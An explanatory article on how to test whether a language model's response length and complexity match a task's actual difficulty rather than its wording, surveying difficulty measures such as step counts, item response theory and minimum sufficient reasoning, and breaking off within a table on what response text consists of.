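# How to measure whether a language model's response fits the difficulty of the task

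## What it means for a response to fit the difficulty of a task

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. It builds the reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes computation to produce and time to read. Some prompts need a handful of tokens and others need many thousands. A reply fits its task when its length matches the amount of work the task requires, but models do not always achieve this. A long, elaborate reply may mean that the problem was hard, or only that the question sounded scholarly, and readers often can't tell which from the reply alone.

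"How many ways can I pick 2 people from 5?" is an easy counting problem. There are five choices for the first person and four for the second, which makes 20 ordered picks, and each pair is counted twice, so the answer is 10. "Determine the cardinality of the family of two-element subsets of a five-element set" is the same question in technical language. Cardinality is the number of things in a collection, a subset is a selection from a set, and a family is a collection of such selections. Once a reader has translated these terms, the second version is no harder than the first, so a well-fitted model should do about the same work for both. If it answers the first with "10" and the second with a page of set theory and a short program, the difference comes from the wording.

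### The terms

*Actual difficulty* is how much work a task requires, regardless of how the task is worded. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) strictly define a question's complexity as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution, where an elementary step is one move of a fixed Turing machine (an idealised computer). They add that this number generally can't be found in practice, because proving that a solution is the shortest can require searching an exponentially large space. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as the number of operations that a problem's author built into it.

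*Apparent sophistication* is how advanced a question sounds, through its vocabulary, syntax, formality and notation. *Register* is the variety of language that suits a setting, such as casual, technical or academic. Some features of register can be counted. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality by, among other things, Latinate vocabulary, word length, nouns with endings like *-tion* and *-ity*, and passive verbs. The phrase "Determine the cardinality" has most of these features. Register and apparent sophistication overlap but are not the same. A resignation letter is formal but need not sound advanced, and a mathematician can ask an advanced question in slang.

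*Response complexity* covers a response's length, structure and machinery, meaning the formalism, named concepts, code or tool calls it uses. These need separate measurements because one can rise while another falls. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tracks jargon, information and length as models raise a response through increasing levels of complexity. Length generally rose with the level, but jargon and information rose for some inputs and fell for others, even within one model. Where only length rose, the extra text sometimes made the matter easier to understand by spelling it out.

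Many current models also split their output into a *reasoning trace* and a *visible answer*. The reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model generates before it answers. Some providers hide it or show only a summary. The visible answer is the part addressed to the user.

### Two conditions of proportionality

A model's responses are proportionate to difficulty when they meet two conditions:

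1. In the same wording, response complexity rises with actual difficulty.
2. At the same actual difficulty, response complexity does not change with the wording.

Both conditions apply to averages over repeated runs, because a model given the same prompt twice will rarely write the same amount. The counting problem tests the second condition, but testing the first requires a harder counting problem worded just as casually.

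Zhang and colleagues define a similar requirement for the reasoning trace. Their "monotonicity" requires that if one question is no more complex than another, the expected number of reasoning tokens for it is no greater. Read literally, this covers much of the second condition, because two wordings of one problem have the same complexity (ignoring the small effort of parsing them) and so must have the same expected number of tokens. It covers less of the first, because a model that spent 500 tokens on every question would satisfy monotonicity. Their test is narrower than the rule. A script raises the number of steps in a problem template from 1 to 30, which changes the difficulty but not the register. Most of the ten reasoning models they tested, which included distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, followed the ordering reasonably well.

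Their opening example is an exception. DeepSeek-R1 received a squaring question and a composite question that contained it, asking for a sum first and then the square. The model used about 300 more reasoning tokens on the squaring question than on the composite one, and its accuracy on the squaring question was 12.5% lower.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a stronger law, that reasoning tokens grow in direct proportion to complexity. The two conditions here do not require this, so a task twice as hard does not need a response twice as long. But a model that goes from 500 tokens to 510 while the necessary work grows tenfold technically meets the first condition, so a tester has to report how steeply response length rises as well as whether it does.

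### Four ways to fail

A model may give responses of the same size at every difficulty, which breaks the first condition. This seems to be rare among reasoning models, since *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that trace lengths differed by an order of magnitude between kinds of task. It is more plausible that response size stays the same only above some threshold of difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines how efficiently models use tokens on logic puzzles whose difficulty depends on the number of people and attributes to track. Efficiency dropped steeply when the puzzles went from trivial to non-trivial, and further increases in difficulty had less and less effect. The paper suggests that many models settle on one broad strategy as soon as a puzzle requires explicit tracking. This is only weak evidence for such a threshold, because one strategy can still produce traces of different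 lengths.

A model that writes too much on every task is harder to catch, because it can satisfy both conditions. Suppose a model always writes ten times what the task needs. The length of its responses rises with difficulty and doesn't depend on the wording, but nine tenths of each response is waste. Catching this requires an outside reference, the *minimum sufficient length*, which is the shortest output known to solve the task correctly. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) provides evidence that extra length helps little on easy questions. It compares shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and on easy ones accuracy stayed high at nearly every length and fell slightly among the longest attempts.

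A response breaks the second condition if its size depends on how the request is worded, as in the counting example. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, come close to testing this directly. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version had hedges, tag questions, "we" in place of "I" and expressive adjectives, which linguists find more often in women's writing; the other had none of these. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same task. Across GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, the hedged versions tended to produce plainer and more readable documents, but length changed only for some combinations of model and document. Wording clearly affected the style of these responses, but the evidence that it affected their size is weaker. The models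 are also old, and an email has no fixed difficulty as a counting problem does.

The remaining failure is too little effort on hard tasks. A model's responses may get longer with difficulty but too slowly, or the model may give up past some point. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) describes what looks like giving up. On logic problems with a definite true or false answer, completion length grew with the paper's measure of logical complexity. On problems labeled "Uncertain", the responses were either long derivations of mixed correctness or very short replies that just declared the answer uncertain, even when the problem was of moderate to high complexity. Some of those short replies may be correct, so a tester cannot identify too little effort from length alone.

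Making a short response to a hard task longer does not always improve it. In *To Think or Not to Think*, accuracy on the hardest questions was low at every length, so more tokens would have changed little. Length mattered most on questions that the model could solve some of the time. Accuracy on those questions peaked near the average length of the correct attempts or slightly below it, and was lower for shorter and longer responses.

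### Separate standards for the trace and the visible answer

A hard problem can have a one-line answer. Checking whether a 60-digit number is prime takes real work, but the user wants only "yes" or "no". A request to write out the multiplication tables up to 20 needs a long answer but hardly any thought. The total number of output tokens doesn't distinguish these cases, since a model that reasons for 950 tokens and answers in 50 has the same total as one that reasons for 50 and answers in 950.

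The trace should match the work of finding the answer, so both conditions apply to it unchanged. The visible answer should instead match what the user asked to receive. If that is a proof or a working program, it usually grows with the difficulty, so the first condition still applies. If it is a number or a yes, the first condition doesn't apply, and a visible answer that gets longer as the problems get harder is padded. The second condition applies to the visible answer, except that a model may reasonably adapt its vocabulary to the person asking. For example, "The cardinality is 10" is a fine reply to the ornate question because it adapts the vocabulary without adding unnecessary length.

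Even the length of the trace measures computation only indirectly. *Logical Phase Transitions* treats completion length as an imperfect proxy for internal computation. In its data, longer completions were associated with lower accuracy, a sign that the model was having difficulty with the task.

### Why usage data cannot settle the matter

Companies that run language models hold records of millions of real exchanges. Of the figures they have published, the most relevant to whether responses fit the difficulty of tasks comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled one million conversations from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. Most of these were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude itself then estimated how many years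 of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt and each response. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Appel and colleagues take this correlation to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* covers the finding under the heading "Better prompts lead to better answers". Both interpretations treat the prompt as a cause, and both equate the reading level of a response with its quality, which the correlation does not measure.

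One obstacle is that each data point is the average of a whole country or state, and averaging cancels the variation among individual conversations that we want to measure. Imagine three regions where the average prompt and the average response both require 11, 12 and 13 years of schooling, respectively. The averages correlate perfectly. But if prompts and responses vary independently inside each region, each with a standard deviation of three years, the correlation across individual conversations is only about 0.07. The real data are surely less extreme, but we can't tell by how much from the regional figure alone. In the same report, the level of averaging changes the sign of a result. Claude's success rate falls with the schooling level of prompts across countries and rises with it across US states, although the rise is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes other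 variables.

Even with perfect data on individuals, a deeper obstacle would remain, because hard tasks tend to come in hard language. In the November sample, prompts asking for help with software took an average of 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and prompts about everyday personal matters took 9.1. Claude estimated that the software tasks would also have taken a professional longer without AI (3.3 hours against 1.8), and it judged its own work on them successful less often (61% against 78%). In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) also found that longer-standing users bring both more challenging tasks and prompts that take more schooling to understand. A similar link appears outside Claude's customers. In *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models failed more often on mathematics problems with longer statements, so even the length of a question carries some information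 about its difficulty.

A model could set the level of its response by the difficulty of the task alone, or it could only copy the level of the prompt's wording. If difficulty and wording correlate at 0.925 across countries, the first model's responses will also correlate with the wording at 0.925, without any imitation. The second model's responses will reach the same figure if its copying is slightly noisy. The published correlation therefore cannot distinguish between the two models. Difficulty and wording are entangled in Appel and colleagues' own usage, where the schooling level of the prompt represents the user's sophistication in one chapter and is their "core measure of task complexity" in the next.

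In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) later compared the reading levels of prompts and responses across the kinds of output people request, from recipes to academic papers, and reported a correlation of 0.87 "across conversations". This comparison avoids the problem of geography but not the confounding, since a request for an academic paper is usually both harder and more formally worded than a request for a recipe. Claude's responses averaged about one year of schooling above the prompts, with the widest gap for images and graphics (2.6 years) and almost none for academic papers. Anthropic allows that some of the gap "may simply be register", because people type tersely and Claude replies in polished prose. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* similarly reports that models defaulted to a fairly formal register even in neutral contexts.

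Reading level is only a small part of response complexity. Two responses with a reading level of 14 years can differ tenfold in length, and one can contain a formal proof where the other has a single sentence. To separate a task's difficulty from its wording, someone has to give a model the same problem in two registers, and users who ask Claude for a recipe or a bug fix have little reason to phrase the same request in two ways.

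## Choosing a measure of actual difficulty

Testers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on wording. They use it to confirm that two versions of a problem in different registers are equally hard, and to determine which of two problems is harder when checking whether responses grow with difficulty. Difficulty is strictly defined as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution, but this generally can't be used as a measure, so every practical measure is a substitute that captures only part of the work.

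### Difficulty built into generated tasks

The most direct substitute is to set the difficulty when generating the problem. A script takes a template such as "start with 7, add 3, double the result" and chains as many operations as the tester wants, so the number of operations is the measure of difficulty. Nobody has to solve the problems to rate their difficulty, a model can't have memorised newly generated problems, and the template keeps the register constant. Zhang and colleagues' problems of 1 to 30 steps work this way, as do logic puzzles made harder by adding people and attributes.

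A step count describes the problem author's route to the answer, and a solver may find a shorter one. A problem that adds 3 forty times and then subtracts 3 forty times has eighty built-in steps but needs almost no work. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to step counts for this reason, and because the counts don't reflect how hard the arithmetic is. Multiplying 2 by 3 and multiplying 487 by 963 each count as one step. Difficulty also depends on the tools available, since a calculator makes both about equally easy.

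For a few problems, theory sets a lower limit on how much reasoning is needed. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves such limits for an idealised language model that can pass only a fixed amount of information from one part of its input to the rest. To decide whether a string of *n* symbols has more ones than zeros, this model needs a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to *n*. To decide whether a path connects two points in a network, the number grows at least in proportion to the number of links. The proofs cover every possible chain of reasoning, so the limits don't depend on how any real model tends to reason. However, they give only a rate of growth, so a tester can't use them to work out whether a string of 100 symbols needs 50 tokens or 500.

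### Human times, pass rates and expert labels

Solving time is the closest human measure to the everyday idea of work, and it applies to tasks that no script can generate, such as fixing a bug in a real program. It is expensive to measure because someone has to time people, and the result depends heavily on who they are. Solving time also includes reading and typing, which are very little work for a model.

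Pass rates are easier to find because exams and competitions record them, but they measure how often people go wrong, not how much work a correct answer takes. *The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 770 Indonesian undergraduates to 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Only 34.2% chose the right answer to 100 ÷ ½, which is 200. Common wrong answers were 50 and 100, which the paper traces to the belief that dividing makes a number smaller. The question takes only one step, but it would count as hard if ranked by pass rate, and a model that correctly answered "200" and stopped would seem to be doing too little.

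Where expert labels already exist, using them requires no new labeling. In mathematics, they often come from the competition that set the problem. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) reports that the benchmarks HARP and Omni-MATH both take their levels from a ten-point scale that the website Art of Problem Solving uses to compare competitions. Such labels can predict human results well. On 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, an American contest for undergraduates, the correlation between expert level and human scores had a magnitude of 0.80. But the labels are coarse. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, has only five levels, so two problems at level 3 may differ considerably in difficulty.

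### Model pass rates

Since the responses under test come from models, it makes sense to measure difficulty by how models perform. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's difficulty for one model as the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, then averages this over several models. If a model fails 3 times in 10, the question's difficulty for that model is 0.3. The method is easy to apply and works for any question with a checkable answer.

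A pass rate can't rank questions that models always get right or always get wrong. Pu and colleagues found few easy questions in the benchmarks they started with, so they wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 trivial questions about mathematics, conversation, code and everyday writing tasks. A pass rate can confirm that most of these are easy, but it can't rank them. Memorisation also distorts the measure, since a hard problem whose solution appeared in the training data will look easy.

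A more serious problem for a study of wording is that model-based difficulty can depend on the wording itself. *RIDE* describes its own model-based difficulty as the challenge that "a specific question format poses" to a model. If ornate wording makes models fail more often, the ornate version gets a higher difficulty score, and a longer response to it looks justified. Measuring the pass rate once, on the plain version, and using it for both versions avoids this. The pass rate and the response lengths should also come from separate runs. Otherwise one long, failed attempt raises both the difficulty score and the measured length, which creates a link between them.

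### Item response theory

A raw pass rate depends on who attempted the question. A competition's final problem may have a higher pass rate than its first if only the strongest contestants ever saw it. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its two-parameter formula is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

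Here P(correct) is the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The test-taker's ability is θ (theta), usually on a scale with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The question's difficulty, b, is the point on that scale at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The question's *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. A program estimates θ, b and a by finding the values that best fit a table of who answered which questions correctly.

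For 100 ÷ ½, La Hadi and colleagues estimated b at 0.667. They do not report the value of a for this question, so this example uses 1.20, the average across their test. For a student of average ability, θ is 0 and the exponent is −1.20 × (0 − 0.667), or about 0.80. Since exp(0.80) is about 2.23, the student's chance of answering correctly is 1/3.23, or 31%. A student with θ = 0.667 has a chance of exactly 50%, and one with θ = 2 has a chance of 83%. Averaging the formula over a normal distribution of abilities gives a predicted success rate of about 35%, close to the actual rate of 34.2%.

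Another question from the same test shows what a adds. It asked students to estimate 12/13 + 7/8, and 38.4% got it right, so it was easier than the division question by pass rate but had a higher b, at 0.843. A flat curve explains the difference. If a were about 0.6, weak students would do fairly well on the question and strong students fairly badly, and the chance of success would reach 50% only at a higher ability. Pass rate and b can therefore rank the difficulty of two questions in opposite orders, even when both are calculated from the same students' answers.

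Many studies use a simpler version, the Rasch model, which gives every question the same a. La Hadi and colleagues rejected it because their values of a ran from 0.28 to 1.83. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, keep a fixed but add a guessing term c for multiple-choice questions:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

With four options, c is about 0.25, so even the weakest test-taker has roughly a one-in-four chance of answering correctly. For programming contests and chess puzzles, where people improve over time, Ding and colleagues use Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive games. It treats each attempt as a game between the person and the problem, and raises the problem's rating when the person fails to solve it.

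The test-takers can also be models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of benchmark scores. Each dataset had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. As a check, the paper tested Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates, and their accuracy fell steadily as the estimated difficulty rose. *RIDE* used only 35 models for 2,000 questions, so each estimate is based on 35 right-or-wrong results.

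Item response theory ranks questions well, but its scale has no natural zero, so a question with difficulty b = 2 is not twice as hard as one with b = 1. Difficulty estimates from different datasets are not comparable either. Kordi and colleagues fitted each dataset separately, and Ding and colleagues rescaled their difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so a chess problem and a mathematics problem both rated 0.5 need not involve the same amount of work. The estimates also depend on the population that took the test, and people differ greatly from models.

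### How far human and model difficulty diverge

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared difficulty for models with difficulty for humans on exam questions that real students had tried. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and correlated the resulting ranking of questions with human difficulty. The correlation was 0.39 for SAT mathematics, about 0.3 for two sets of reading questions and 0.13 for the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

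Human and model difficulty disagree mostly on questions that are hard for humans but easy for models. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for humans, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics the figure was 32.2%. Questions that were easy for humans but that most models got wrong made up at most 1.3%. Part of the low medical correlation is a ceiling effect, because 75.6% of all the medical questions were solved by more than 90% of the models, which leaves little variation in model difficulty. If a model gave responses of the same length to all of those questions, a tester using the human labels could conclude that it had failed to adapt, when it may have found nearly all of them equally easy.

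Helzerman and colleagues found a mismatch between expert difficulty levels and difficulty for models at the hard end of the scale. They tested GPT-4o mini and five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. On HARP and Omni-MATH, some measures taken from the models' solutions correlated moderately with expert level, at around 0.35 to 0.40. On the Putnam problems, these correlations fell below 0.10, and the models' accuracy stayed about constant across three levels while human accuracy dropped. Three neighbouring levels leave little room for a correlation, but the correlation for human scores reached 0.80 over the same range. These models were small or already old in 2026, and level 9 might well be harder than level 7 for a stronger model.

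Features of the reference solution do not reliably predict how difficult a task is for a model. Kordi and colleagues compared model difficulty with the number of reasoning steps in the reference solution and found a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. The length of the reference answer correlated with model difficulty at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

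Ding and colleagues are more optimistic about using models as stand-ins for people. They showed participants pairs of problems and asked which was harder. On GSM8K, the majority's answers matched the model-based ranking well, but many participants said they couldn't easily rank pairs of science or common-sense questions. Ding and colleagues think GSM8K did better because the amount of reasoning in an arithmetic problem is easier to measure. That may not extend to harder mathematics, since the number of steps in MATH problems was not linked to their difficulty for models.

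Asking a model to rate a task's difficulty is unreliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, such ratings correlated with human difficulty at only 0.28 on average. They also barely predicted which questions the model itself would get wrong (a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). The four late-2025 systems that La Hadi and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, rated the difficulty of 100 ÷ ½ between 6 and 18 out of 100. These ratings were badly wrong as a prediction of what students would find hard, though they seem about right as an estimate of the work involved.

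### Response length as a measure of difficulty

Some researchers use a model's average trace length as the measure of a question's difficulty, because length is easy to count and seems to reflect effort. Anyone who then tests whether response length increases with difficulty is bound to find that it does, because difficulty was defined by length.

A model might answer the plain version of the counting problem with "10" and the ornate version with a page of set theory. If difficulty is measured by the model's average response length, the ornate version counts as much harder, so the longer answer seems to fit and the test fails to detect the problem. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because the habit appears in every run. Using the lengths of other models' responses helps only if those models don't share the habit.

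*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) rejects average length for a similar reason: unnecessary reasoning inflates it. This paper and others measure the least reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. Several methods can find this minimum, and they avoid the circularity to different degrees.

**The length of the shortest correct attempt** is one measure of a question's difficulty. Pu and colleagues sample many answers to each question from a group of models and take the shortest reasoning chain that led to a correct one. Using the minimum instead of the average excludes most of a model's rambling. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, the longest and shortest attempts at the same question differed by 13,662 tokens on average. However, if a model always writes ten times what it needs, its shortest attempt is also ten times too long, so the minimum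 should come from a varied group of models. Even then, it is only the shortest chain found so far, and a lucky guess can make it far too short.

One measure of a question's difficulty is the shortest response with which a model still answers it correctly. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tests GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of 500 mathematics questions, using 31 prompts to vary response length, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" and word limits. For each model and question, it looks for a threshold length, the *token complexity*, above which the model is right and below which it is wrong. On one MATH problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, which correctly separated right answers from wrong ones for 29 of the 31 prompts.

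Across models and datasets, the thresholds classified between 89.8% and 97.4% of outcomes correctly. These figures are inflated because Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold to fit the same outcomes it then classified, and because a question that a model always or never solves gets a perfect score whatever the lengths. Still, the measure depends less than an average does on how much a model tends to write, because the prompts force the length to vary. It is still specific to each model, and it is infinite for a question the model never solves.

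**The earliest sufficient point in a trace.** Caldarella and colleagues split a finished trace into steps at its line breaks. They cut the trace off before the first step and after each step, and force the model to answer each time. The *first correct index* is the earliest cut at which the answer is right, and they measure the question's difficulty for that model by the amount of reasoning before that cut. If the model reaches the answer after 4 steps and then writes 30 more, the difficulty is 4. They tested mainly models that reason about images as well as text. On problems the model solved, the first correct index was often zero, even in benchmarks considered hard.

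A forced answer can also be right by luck, and a long trace gives many chances for this. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost an early correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This suggests that luck doesn't explain most early correct answers, but the score for any single question could still be due to luck. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces this risk by sampling the answer repeatedly. It also cuts the trace after each step, but it records the share of sampled answers that are correct. A tester can then require, say, 90% correct before calling the reasoning sufficient.

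The earliest-point method is still partly circular because the index can never exceed the length of the trace. Even if the correct answer first appeared at a random point in every trace, it would appear later on average in longer traces, so the measured difficulty would correlate with length without containing any information about the question. Traces that never reach the right answer make this worse, because Caldarella and colleagues assign them the maximum length when calculating averages. A tester can remove this circularity by taking the index from one set of models and the response lengths from another. The method also requires a trace that the tester can see and cut, which rules out models whose providers hide it.

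All three measures distinguish poorly between easy questions. When Lee, Che and Peng told GPT-4o to give only the final answer, it got 42% of its MMLU-Pro mathematics questions right, using about ten tokens each. Any minimum-reasoning measure rates those questions as about equally easy, although a person would find some much harder than others.

### Steps, states and knowledge

These measures disagree partly because difficulty has several components. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) separated two of them, the number of states and the number of steps, in an experiment with *finite-state* tasks. In such a task, the solver is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the input. For example, to find out whether 00110 contains an even or odd number of ones, one can read the digits from left to right and keep track of whether the count so far is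 even or odd. This takes two states and five steps, and a longer string would take more steps but still only two states.

Lee, Rush and Vafa used ten tasks of this kind. In one, people swap objects, so the number of objects sets the number of states and the number of swaps sets the number of steps. The researchers gave the models no instructions about length. For each model and task, they sorted the responses by length and found the length at which accuracy peaked, which they call the *critical length*. They then varied the numbers of steps and states and measured how the critical length changed.

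The critical length rose strongly with the number of steps, with an average correlation of 0.80 across 11 models, but only weakly with the number of states, at 0.23. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, and 0.76 and 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation with states ranged from −0.88 to 0.84 across models, while the correlation with steps was at least 0.60 for every model. The critical length is the best length, which may differ from the length a model usually writes, and the experiment doesn't show that forcing a response to that length would make it correct.

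Someone who makes a puzzle harder by adding objects may see response length barely change and conclude that the model isn't adapting to difficulty. The same model may adapt well when the puzzle gets more swaps. Pass rates alone don't determine how long a response should be, because Lee, Rush and Vafa also found tasks with similar accuracy but different critical lengths.

Difficulty also depends on knowledge. A question about a rare disease may be hard because few people know the relevant fact, and a solver who doesn't know it gains little by reasoning longer. A short reply can therefore be proportionate even if most doctors would answer the question wrong.

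### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what the tester wants to find out.

| Purpose | Measure | Existing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether responses grow with work, in fixed wording | Built-in number of steps, with everything else held constant | Finite-state tasks such as those of Lee, Rush and Vafa |
| Grade real mathematics problems roughly | Expert levels | MATH (5 levels), HARP (6), Omni-MATH (9) |
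| Grade problems finely by what people find hard | Item response theory or Glicko-2 on human results | Competition mathematics, Codeforces and Lichess sets in Easy2Hard-Bench |
| Grade problems finely by what models find hard | Item response theory on model results | GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande sets in Easy2Hard-Bench |
| See how a model handles trivial questions | Selection by hand, confirmed by pass rates | DUMB500 |
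| Estimate how much of a response was necessary | Minimum sufficient reasoning, taken from other models | Usually needs new runs |

Problems generated with a set number of steps are the best starting point for testing the first condition of proportionality, that response complexity rises with difficulty when the wording stays the same. Sets of real problems are a useful second test, but they confound difficulty with wording. On HARP, for example, Helzerman and colleagues found that harder problems also had longer statements. If response length rises both with MATH level and with the number of steps in generated problems, the two results together are much stronger evidence of a real effect of difficulty than either alone.

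Easy2Hard-Bench gives each problem's difficulty a margin of error, which helps in choosing problems that differ in difficulty. A question about two people frosting cupcakes is rated 0.134 ± 0.044, and one about the distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table is rated 0.784 ± 0.018, so the second is almost certainly harder. Problems whose margins overlap should count as equally hard. The form of the answer also matters. Every chess puzzle in the set has a single move as its answer, so only the reasoning trace can be expected to get longer as the puzzles get harder.

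A fine scale is less important for the second condition, that wording alone does not change the response. Difficulty should be measured on the plain version of each problem, and both versions should get that score. The scores can then be used to check whether wording has a larger effect on easy problems than on hard ones, and five levels may be enough for that.

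## Measuring the length, structure and machinery of a response

A script can measure a response's length and structure. Measuring its machinery requires someone to decide what each item in the response contributes to the answer, so it needs a rubric and a check on whoever applies the rubric.

### Units of length

Tokens are the natural unit for the cost of a response, since providers charge by them. They are a poor unit for comparing length across models, because different model families use different *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The tokenizers with the most and fewest characters per token differed by about 20–50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for digits and emoji. One model's response can therefore contain 30% more tokens than another's when the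 texts are equally long.

The number of characters per token also varies with the kind of text, which affects tests of a single model. Roberts and colleagues found that essays fit about 25% more characters into each token than technical papers do. Suppose a model answers a plain question in everyday prose and the ornate version in technical prose, using the same number of characters. The second answer takes about 25% more tokens, so the *wording ratio*, which is response size under ornate wording divided by response size under plain wording, is about 1.25 when measured in tokens but 1 when measured in characters.

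Character counts avoid this problem, and they work for code and formulas as well as prose. YapBench, a benchmark for over-long answers, bases its score on them. But writing "utilise" instead of "use" raises the character count without adding meaning. Word counts are less sensitive to such choices, though it is often unclear what counts as a word in code or a formula.

The common rule that a token is about 0.75 words is too rough for converting between tokens and words. In Roberts and colleagues' tests, the 10,000 most common English words averaged closer to 0.6 words per token for DeepSeek and Mistral, while the 5,000 most common averaged well above 0.75 for Claude and Gemini. Words drawn at random from a large English dictionary averaged only 0.35 to 0.45.

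A reasonable default is to use characters when comparing models, add word counts for prose, and keep tokens for cost within one model. Comparing the units is also useful. If the wording ratio is 1.2 in characters and 1.0 in words, the model is using longer words, not more of them. Characters are less suitable across languages because a text's character count also depends on the writing system, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out.

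A tester should fix the counting rules in advance, including whether formatting marks count. *The African Language Tax* (2026), for example, converts all text to one standard Unicode form, splits words by a published Unicode rule, and leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

The write-up should also state any limit on output length. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) stopped every response at about 2,000 tokens. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, averaged between 1,216 and 1,672 tokens on each of their five sets of mostly factual questions. The limit probably cut many of its responses short, so the averages might have been higher without it.

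### Where to count the reasoning

The tester should count the reasoning trace and the visible answer separately. If the full trace is available, the tester can measure it in the same unit as the answer. If the provider hides the trace but reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, that number is the best measure available. If the provider reports only a total that includes reasoning, the tester can subtract the tokens in the visible answer, counted with the same tokenizer. The tester can't reliably convert a hidden trace's token count into characters, because nobody outside the provider knows what kind of text the trace contains. The count is therefore best used only for comparisons within one model.

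The length of a summary is no substitute for the length of the trace, since 500-token and 5,000-token traces could both have one-paragraph summaries. If the provider gives no count, the trace length should be recorded as missing, not zero.

Turning the reasoning mode off does not reliably avoid these difficulties, because models often then reason in the visible answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. On yes/no questions, most of the models gave only the answer 80–100% of the time. On open-ended mathematics problems they almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its responses.

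When told to answer directly without any reasoning, the models still showed reasoning in 62.0% of open-ended responses, down from 99.7%. In the five models whose reasoning can be switched off completely, average accuracy also fell by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that some of the text they dropped had helped them answer correctly.

A tester who compares visible answers with reasoning on and off may find them longer with reasoning off only because the reasoning has moved into them. Lei and colleagues find the final answer in the output and treat all readable text before it as pre-answer text, whether the provider labels it trace or answer. A tester can do the same and separately record the number of hidden reasoning tokens, the length of the visible text before the final answer, and the length of the final answer with anything that follows it.

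The form of the requested answer can also affect how often a model reasons visibly. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions as yes/no and open-ended questions. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 87% of its responses to the multiple-choice versions, 37% to the yes/no versions and 90% to the open-ended versions. Two prompts meant to differ only in register must therefore ask for the same form of answer, or the form alone could change the length.

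### What the length consists of

Two 200-word responses can differ greatly in content. Poddar and colleagues sorted the text of responses into six categories, and two of the researchers marked up 500 responses from ten models.

| Category | Example, for "What is the capital of France?" | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris" | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | A remark about the city's art | 21% |
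| Irrelevant information | A remark about cooking | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | How the model worked out the answer | 11.5% |
| Conversational additions | An offer of further help | 5% |
| Redundant information | The same answer in other words | About 2% (the remainder) |

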